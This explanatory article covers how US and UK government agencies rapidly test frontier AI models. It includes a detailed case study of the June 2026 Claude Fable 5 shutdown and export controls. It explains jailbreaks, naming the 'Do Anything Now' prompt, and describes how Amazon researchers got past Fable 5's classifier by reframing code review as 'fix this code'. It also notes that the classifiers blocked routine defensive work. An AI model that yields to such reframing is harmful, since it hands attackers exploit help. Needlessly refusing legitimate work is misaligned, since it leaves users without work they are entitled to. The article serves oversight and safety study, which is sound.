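# Rapid government testing of frontier AI models: agencies, methods and speed

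## What rapid government testing of AI models is for

In rapid government testing, public agencies have only days or weeks to judge whether an AI model is dangerous. They test large general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, mainly to see whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in the British government's science and technology department, do much of this testing. Neither licenses models, but both report to the developer and to officials who hold other powers. The US government used such powers in June 2026, when it put export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a reported way around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable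 5* (2026).

### Frontier models and their safeguards

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so the list changes every few months. Testers have to guess which models belong on it before testing them. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes picking systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, with the computing power used in training as a rough guide, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The institute acknowledged that this could miss some risky systems. The US government uses a narrower term, *covered frontier model*. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies it to models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking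 would presumably fall outside it, though outsiders cannot check because the order contains no public definition, which the Federation of American Scientists criticized in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

The same AI ability can often be used for good or harm. For example, a model that can find software flaws for an owner to repair can also find them for an attacker. Developers therefore add protections. For Fable 5, Anthropic listed access controls (limits on who may use the model), safety training that makes the model decline some requests, monitoring of usage after the fact, and safety classifiers. A *safety classifier* is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Classifiers can block harmless content or let harmful content through, and the developer chooses which mistakes to tolerate. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers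 to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the best-known early example, the "Do Anything Now" prompt. People could add this block of text to almost any forbidden question to get an answer out of the first ChatGPT. It was a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one that works for a whole class of forbidden requests. Most jailbreaks are narrower and open up one request or a handful. The difference is one of degree, and CNAS would grade a jailbreak by whether it works on a single prompt, on many prompts in one field, or across several fields. So when a developer announces that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, the meaning of the claim depends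 on which class of requests the developer has in mind.

### Why testers separate capabilities from safeguards

A *capability test* measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. A *safeguard test* measures how well the protections stop harmful use, so testers need the protected version that users will get. Much safeguard testing is *red-teaming*, in which authorised testers deliberately try to make a system fail. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) uses the term more broadly, for experts spending time with a model to explore its capabilities as well as test its safeguards.

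The split is needed because a refusal doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability. A model that will not write attack code may be incapable of it, or a classifier may have stepped in, and the difference matters a great deal if somebody gets past the classifier. Fable 5 is a clear example because Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. On tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), Anthropic found it far ahead of the company's older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers caught the cyber tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or rerouted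 them to the weaker model. A government agency with only public access would have spent part of its week measuring the older model.

Results from testing a model's safeguards need to be read alongside results from testing its capabilities. Late in 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, CAISI's earlier name) and UK AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the US institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that the model solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards that US AISI tested. These weak safeguards were not very alarming, because the model was no better at hacking than what people could already use. Had it solved three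 times as many challenges, the same jailbreak result would have been alarming. With Fable 5, the underlying model was far ahead of the older one, and the case for a general release rested heavily on the safeguards.

### The two occasions for a rapid test

Most planned tests happen when a new model is nearing release. Testers check what the model can do that available models cannot, and whether its safeguards will hold for the people about to receive it. The developer wants the results before its launch date, and officials are waiting for them to decide which hospitals, banks and utilities should get the model early to find holes in their own systems. Under the White House order, developers may volunteer a covered frontier model to the government for up to 30 days before they give it to other *trusted partners*, organisations with early access to a restricted model, usually to defend important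 systems. The order expressly creates no licence or preclearance requirement, so the agencies cannot use it to delay a launch until they finish testing, and late results may come after the model is released.

The other occasion is a reported jailbreak, or some other incident, in a model that people already use. Testers must establish whether the report is true and how much the technique gives an attacker beyond what is available elsewhere. CNAS recommends a standing process in which officials take in the report, reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models and grade its severity before deciding whom to tell. The comparison with other models strongly affects the grade. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw when no other tool could would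 have been serious. The same output today would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic has an interest in this way of scoring, since it lowers the severity of any jailbreak whose results a rival's model can match. The logic still seems right, and an agency with access to the other models can check the comparison itself.

Reports of jailbreaks arrive without warning, and people need test results quickly. The developer has to decide whether to patch, restrict or withdraw the model, and officials have to decide whether to leave that choice to the developer. Meanwhile, attackers may be using the technique, and customers who have built the model into their work could lose access to it if the developer or officials overreact.

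Governments can also test models without waiting for a report. UK AISI would retest a released model after a significant change to it, such as a connection to web search or an option for customers to train it further, and after outsiders discover new ways to draw out its abilities or get round its safeguards. Protections that were adequate at launch can become inadequate even if the model has not changed, according to UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Investigators sometimes test models without any such trigger. In November 2026, staff of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the guardrails on all four, according to Dille (2026), *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*.

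### Why governments test when developers already do

Developers run their own capability tests and red teams, with more money than government testers have, but they lack classified knowledge of threats. To judge that a model is dangerous, testers need to understand how its help would lead to actual harm, and UK AISI notes that this often takes highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might follow them. A company can measure whether its model correctly explains a difficult step in growing a pathogen. An intelligence service might know whether that step is the one holding back a particular group, but could not easily tell the company. Government testers can get such knowledge from other agencies. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, when the US and British institutes tested o1 in late 2024, specialists from the National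 Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

The more familiar argument for government testing is independence. A company that has invested heavily in a model also chooses which risks to test it for, when to stop testing and how to word the results. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, writes that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. When Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from general release, UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. But an agency can also lose some of its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated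 Press story, cites two former officials who said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and outsiders cannot tell whether unpublished tests are honest.

Governments can also compare models across companies. A developer can try its rivals' public products, but it does not normally get their unreleased models or versions with the safeguards off. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

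These comparisons are less precise than they look. US AISI found that o1 solved 45% of its 40 cyber challenges, ten percentage points more than the best comparison model. UK AISI used a different set of 47 challenges and found that o1 solved 36% of those at apprentice level, ten percentage points fewer than the best comparison model. In their earlier technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had warned that their testing software was tuned to Anthropic's models and that scores from small sets of tasks have large errors. Tests like these can probably reveal a big jump in capability, but they are a poor way to rank models with similar capabilities.

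### The case against relying on government testers

One objection to government testing is that governments have fewer people than developers and know the models less well. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, gets, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent head. UK AISI said in early 2024, when it had two dozen researchers, that it could not evaluate every released model. Anthropic, by contrast, moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable 5's launch and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards.

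Government testers know less about a model than its developer does, and this affects their results. The version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but NIST cautioned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher on many of the tests. OpenAI's engineers would have been better placed to fix these problems. Limited testing time makes the results less complete still. The two institutes expected ordinary users to discover further techniques that would raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly than the testers had managed during their limited access.

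This objection is right about what a government test can miss, and people should read the results with that in mind. A dangerous capability is there if testers find it and the finding survives checking, but it may also be there if they find nothing after ten days. However, a bigger team at the developer supplies neither secret intelligence nor a disinterested judge, so the objection is a better argument for lending the government some engineers than for leaving the testing to the company. UK AISI calls itself only a secondary check, does not designate any system as safe, and leaves release decisions to the developers.

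### From safety institutes to security testing

The British government launched its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the Biden administration set up an American one the same year. The two agreed to work together in April 2024, according to UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, and in August the American institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. The first joint pre-release tests made public took place that autumn, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, and o1, which OpenAI released on December 5. The institutes gave each developer their findings before the launch and published a report about two to four weeks after it. The Sonnet report opened with a disclaimer that nobody should take the results as an indication that the model was safe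 or appropriate to release.

In 2025 the British and American governments both took "safety" out of their AI institutes' names. The British one became the AI Security Institute on February 14, and the Trump administration renamed the American one CAISI in June. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presenting the American change as a retreat from regulation "used under the guise of national security". In its AI Action Plan a month later, the administration told CAISI to lead national security assessments of AI models. The testing changed less than the language, since the center kept evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

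### The steps of a rapid test

The work is much the same in both cases, except that testers would normally try to reproduce a reported jailbreak before measuring anything else.

1. Decide which agencies will test and which one leads.
2. Get access to the model, with its safeguards and without them.
3. Bring in engineers from the developer who know the model.
4. Measure its dangerous capabilities against those of models already available.
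5. Attack the safeguards, or reproduce the reported jailbreak and try it on other models.
6. Check the results before the deadline, and note which tests there was no time for.
7. Turn the results into a decision, and publish as much as security allows.

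## The Claude Fable 5 case, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and had switched it off for every customer by Friday night. In between, Amazon researchers found a way around some of its safeguards, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and the Commerce Department put export controls on both Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, reports that the US government had never before stepped in to limit the release of a frontier model. Much of the public information about the case comes from Anthropic or from unnamed people on either side, and these sources disagree about some basic facts.

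### Before the release

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic's strongest models well before they heard of a jailbreak. In April the company had given Mythos, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to 12 technology and financial firms so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. The programme, Project Glasswing, soon added about 40 more US companies, and the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

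The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The case is therefore an imperfect example of officials acting on a test result, since some of them apparently wanted the controls before there was a result.

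The two sides also disagree about whether the government had approved the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted on the night of the shutdown, said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had notified officials of the June 9 date several times and they had not objected. The Commerce Department's own testing had raised no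 significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times.

Administration officials gave a different account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). They claimed that Anthropic had failed to honour the White House's executive order of June 2, and one said the company had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that a jailbreak could happen, because it suspects that no developer can yet build a model that resists every one. The order was voluntary and a week old, and the agencies had until August to set up the testing process it called for, so Anthropic had no finished process to ignore. Officials may well have told the company that they were content, but they had no formal approval to give.

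### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Its researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after the launch. Anthropic later asked Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, to review the researchers' report, and Willison (2026) quotes her description of the method. The researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and turned the output into scripts that test the repairs, in a manual process of several steps.

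The trick works because a model must find a flaw before it can deliberately fix it, and a script that checks the fix will often have to try the attack. In Anthropic's account of the report, Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security teams call such code a proof of concept and often use it to understand a flaw before they fix it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's worry centred on Fable 5's willingness to write proofs of concept, according to people familiar with it.

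Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government learned of the matter almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on Thursday, June 11, during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger AI-assisted cyberattacks pose to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the frontier models, including those of other companies. Amazon shared its report with officials that night, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

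### The order of June 12

It is unclear how much testing the government did before it acted. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that the government ran its own tests once it became clear the issue needed attention, which could mean before or after the order. The NSA's role is also unclear. The agency had reportedly pushed for controls before the launch, but people familiar with the decision told the New York Times that NSA officials had no part in it. Both could be true if the White House and Commerce made the final decision without the agency.

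Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation in July, in testimony to a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said the order had not gone through interagency review because it didn't need to. If CAISI did supply the evaluation, that is hard to reconcile with the report that Commerce's testing had found nothing significant, unless Amazon's findings changed CAISI's assessment in less than a day.

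The two sides disagree on when Friday's argument began. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the government called at about 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without describing it. Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple and that people could do the same with other models. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

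Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model abroad or to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and its own foreign staff. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He relied on a 2018 export-control law, though lawyers dispute whether it covers a model that customers use only over the internet. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to say the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

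By then the government had given the company very little evidence. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had also reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and a report that it believed had led to the order. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, but the company did not know why officials considered it dangerous, so it could neither rebut their reasoning nor tell what repair would satisfy them.

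Officials nevertheless blamed Anthropic's attitude for the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who still advises the president, wrote that the government had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that this was not a real issue and it would do nothing. But a person briefed on Amodei's conversations said the company was happy to discuss the concerns, and a source close to Anthropic said it never refused to resolve them. Officials also portrayed Amodei as hard to reach, while the company said he was on the phone within an hour and fifteen minutes of the White House's call, according to Fortune (2026).

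These accounts overlap more than the people giving them suggest. Anthropic plainly thought the bypass was minor and argued the point while leaving the model up, which officials could easily take as a refusal. But a company cannot retrain and check a safety classifier in 90 minutes, so the only way to meet the deadline was to switch the model off. Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for the weekend while both sides compared results, but that would have cut off a product it said reached hundreds of millions of people because of what it believed was a misunderstanding.

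### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic mainly argued that other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. On the night of the shutdown it said this of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and by June 30 it had run wider tests. In those tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic named eight of them, including the lightweight Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos-level models and had only unlocked routine defensive work that the classifiers had been blocking out of caution.

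This account comes from a party to the dispute, but others support it. Officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute and also found nothing that seemed unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16. Moussouris went furthest and wrote that the technique was not a jailbreak, though Fortune (2026) summarised her view as that the jailbreak was easy but Fable's value to defenders outweighed any risk from attackers using it. She had read the report, but she reviewed it at Anthropic's request, so she was not wholly independent.

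But the comparison settles less than Anthropic implies. It shows that other models could also produce what Amazon got from Fable 5, but not whether the same technique, pushed harder, would have produced something worse. Amazon's researchers worked with catalogued and planted flaws, and weaker models could also find the ones in the report. A test on flaws that easy can't show whether "fix this code" would also have drawn out the underlying model's much greater skill with previously unknown flaws. To find out, testers would have had to run the technique on harder targets and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 and the older models.

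The government was probably worried about that hidden skill. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger protections, so a gap in those protections could matter more than the same gap in a weaker model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* similarly argues that if people can easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable could pose risks big enough to justify government intervention in any other technology. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving users dangerous capabilities were imminent.

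The main disagreement is whether a narrow bypass is a sign that a broad one is near. Anthropic thinks it is not, because it designed its safeguards expecting people to find narrow jailbreaks and tried to make universal ones very hard to find. Thousands of hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak, which is decent evidence for this view. But three ordinary words got past a classifier within about two days of launch, which should lower confidence in how much the red-teamers covered. Anthropic has the stronger argument about the bypass itself, since it produced nothing in these accounts that a weaker model could not.

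### The talks in Washington

The government and Anthropic resumed calls on Saturday, June 13. Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke for the government, and co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck spoke for Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). Senior Anthropic technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday and met Cairncross and other officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Officials also scheduled meetings with the CIA and with White House science adviser Michael Kratsios about how Anthropic would follow the June executive order.

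Commerce teams led the technical discussions. The NSA, the White House science office and Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, also took part. One source told Axios that Washington had involved far more agencies than anyone would expect for a single technical issue.

By Tuesday, Herrera and Nolan report, the talks had reached an impasse with the controls still in place. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. The talks were probably stuck on terms rather than broken off, since a person close to the company told Reuters that its staff were meeting officials virtually every day. On Thursday, June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and would also draw up a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak is seriously dangerous.

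This was a much better question for testers, because a laboratory can measure how often a particular jailbreak works and what the model produces when it does. No finite set of tests can establish that a model will resist every jailbreak.

The US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers arrived wanting to prove that they had already resolved the problem and were only fine-tuning. CAISI and the NSA told them the changes were not good enough, and the company made further fixes. If the official is right, government testing changed the product most at this point in the case. The official did not explain what the first changes had failed to stop.

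Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic's work with the government had brought "significant progress", and he dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter, reports that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion, meaning that the model might reach people who should not have it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew every organisation that would get it. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended on classifiers that officials were still examining.

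A day later most agencies had decided that Fable 5 could safely return as well, but the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon was not a neutral reviewer, as it had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

### The replacement classifier

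Anthropic's eventual fix was a new safety classifier trained to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop printed the figure as 99.9%. If someone tried the technique 100 times and each attempt were independent, they would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once at a 99% block rate, and about a 10% chance at 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also monitors accounts for misuse, but the block rate still matters most for attackers who keep trying. The figure applies only to the specific technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic gave no figure for reworded or adapted versions.

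Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how much more often. Some increase was almost inevitable because people constantly ask coding models to fix code. Moussouris had warned during the dispute that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, some of whom were already complaining that Fable 5 blocked their routine work. If Anthropic is right that the bypass only gave access to routine defensive work, the new classifier added little safety, and its main benefit was getting the model back on the market.

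According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has this verdict only from Anthropic, which benefits from it, and without any scores. It also seems hard to reconcile with the US official's account that CAISI rejected the first fixes. The researchers may have thought the protections were strong overall but wanted this gap closed properly, or the official and the company may each have quoted the part of CAISI's view that suited them.

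### Controls lifted

Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 and wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order had not assigned anyone to approve models. According to DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, he wrote in the letter ending the restrictions that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity.

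Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1. It was still negotiating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad, could have Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

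## Choosing which agencies test and which one leads

In the last days of the Fable 5 dispute, the model stayed offline because two of the many agencies involved had not yet agreed to its return. A government can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance who runs the tests and who makes the final decision.

A government can give all testing to one institute, as Britain does. It can name a lead agency that borrows specialists from the others, which is roughly how the United States worked until June 2026. Or it can let security agencies share control, as they now do for cyber tests under Executive Order 14409.

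### Strengths and weaknesses of each arrangement

A single institute builds expertise quickly because the same people test every model with the same software and keep earlier results for comparison. Companies deal with one office and learn what it needs from them. A single institute can also work fast, as UK AISI did with Mythos. But it has to ask other agencies for classified information about attackers, and they may be slow to share it.

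A lead agency has the same advantages if other agencies lend it staff when needed, as happened on the American side of the o1 tests. But the lead usually can't compel them to help, so the arrangement depends on goodwill or an instruction from the White House.

Shared control by security agencies is best for secrecy. Testers can use real intelligence about hostile hackers, and *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), an otherwise critical article, acknowledges that a classified test gives those hackers little idea of what the government can detect. The agencies also seem more confident about testing than before. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier looks by the intelligence community had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, but that the government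 now felt ready to take a model and test it alone.

The main drawback of sharing control is delay, because each agency has its own mission and several have to agree. In May 2026 a Washington Post source called the conflict between Commerce and national security aides over testing a "knife fight", according to Lawfare. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes another clash, in which the Treasury Secretary thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, but the administration finished its framework for testing such models only in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The president caused some of the delay by postponing the order in May because he disliked parts of it. Still, officials took about four months to agree on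 a process that gives testers at most 30 days with a model.

None of these arrangements guarantees independence, because the testers all work for the executive and a president or minister who wants a particular answer can pressure any of them. Intelligence agencies usually cannot publish their methods and scores, but a civilian institute can, which at least lets outsiders spot a strange result.

### The American bodies and what each brings

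CAISI has the most experience testing commercial models. In May 2026 NIST described it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for such testing. Its agreements with developers allow work in classified settings. It has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so these companies already know whom to contact about a new model.

CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose specialists can join its evaluations and regularly comment on them. The taskforce draws on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It is most useful when time is short, because a tester who needs a virologist with a security clearance will struggle to find one in the week a model arrives, but may already know one from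 the taskforce.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so its staff know how skilled state hackers work and can judge whether those hackers would find a model's attack impressive. The agency has largely escaped the administration's staff cuts, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that a political purge of its leadership in 2025 could hamper its work on the order.

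The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian agencies and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems. It is well placed to judge how a newly found flaw would affect a rural utility, but it has few people to spare. The Brennan Center reported in June that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed a further $700 million cut. But in November, Senate appropriators recommended about $2.68 billion for 2027, some $77 million more than in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

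The Treasury has little experience testing AI, but it has close contact with the banks, which are among the most likely targets of AI-assisted attacks, and Bessent pushed hard for security to count for more in evaluations. The Energy Department's laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons and run some of its fastest computers, which makes them the obvious place to check whether a model gives dangerous nuclear advice. The June order covers only cyber capabilities and does not name the department, so its experts take part mainly through TRAINS. A separate presidential memorandum of June 5 tells the Energy Secretary and several security chiefs to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

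Two White House offices coordinate the other agencies. The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on research. Both are close enough to the president to settle disputes between departments, though neither is a testing laboratory. According to TechCentral.ie, in late April 2026 the cyber office began meeting OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about the coming order, and its lawyers asked the companies' representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements.

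### How Executive Order 14409 divides the work

The White House order splits the job as follows. The access terms for developers come under the framework in the last row.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Run a clearinghouse that finds and checks software flaws and coordinates repairs (section 2(d)) | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
| Build a classified test of cyber capabilities (section 3(a)) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, White House science adviser, Commerce through NIST |
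| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model (section 3(a)) | NSA Director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others in the Pentagon |
| Design the voluntary framework with developers (section 3(b)) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, Commerce through NIST |

The Commerce Department, which houses the testing institute CAISI, only advises on building the test and is not among those the NSA Director consults about covered models. The Director may still consult CAISI, since the agencies can coordinate with others "as appropriate", but he does not have to. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports complaints from some officials that the order told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. It also reports that a national security memo published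 the same week mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats.

The order is also vague about who leads. Its section on frontier models makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible without naming a lead. The Congressional Research Service, which lists the lead agency first for each task, puts the NSA first for the classified test and the Treasury first for the voluntary framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) refers to an NSA-led group. The research service also found it unclear what resources and roles the agencies would have in building the test, and noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

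A second gap concerns biology and chemistry. The order covers only cyber skills, so tests for weapons risks presumably stay with CAISI and its taskforce. A new model that worried officials on both counts would then go through two processes with different leads, and the same company engineers would answer questions in both.

In October President Trump added another layer, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it alongside the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the government's personnel director. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super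 Intelligence Force*). It could still be useful in an emergency, because a group that answers directly to the president can tell departments to stop quarrelling.

### CAISI's condition

CAISI has little money for the work it does. Congress gave it at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center also lacks a secure legal basis. In June the House science committee unanimously backed a bill to write the center into law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was not enough and proposed raising it to $100 million and removing the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both changes because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

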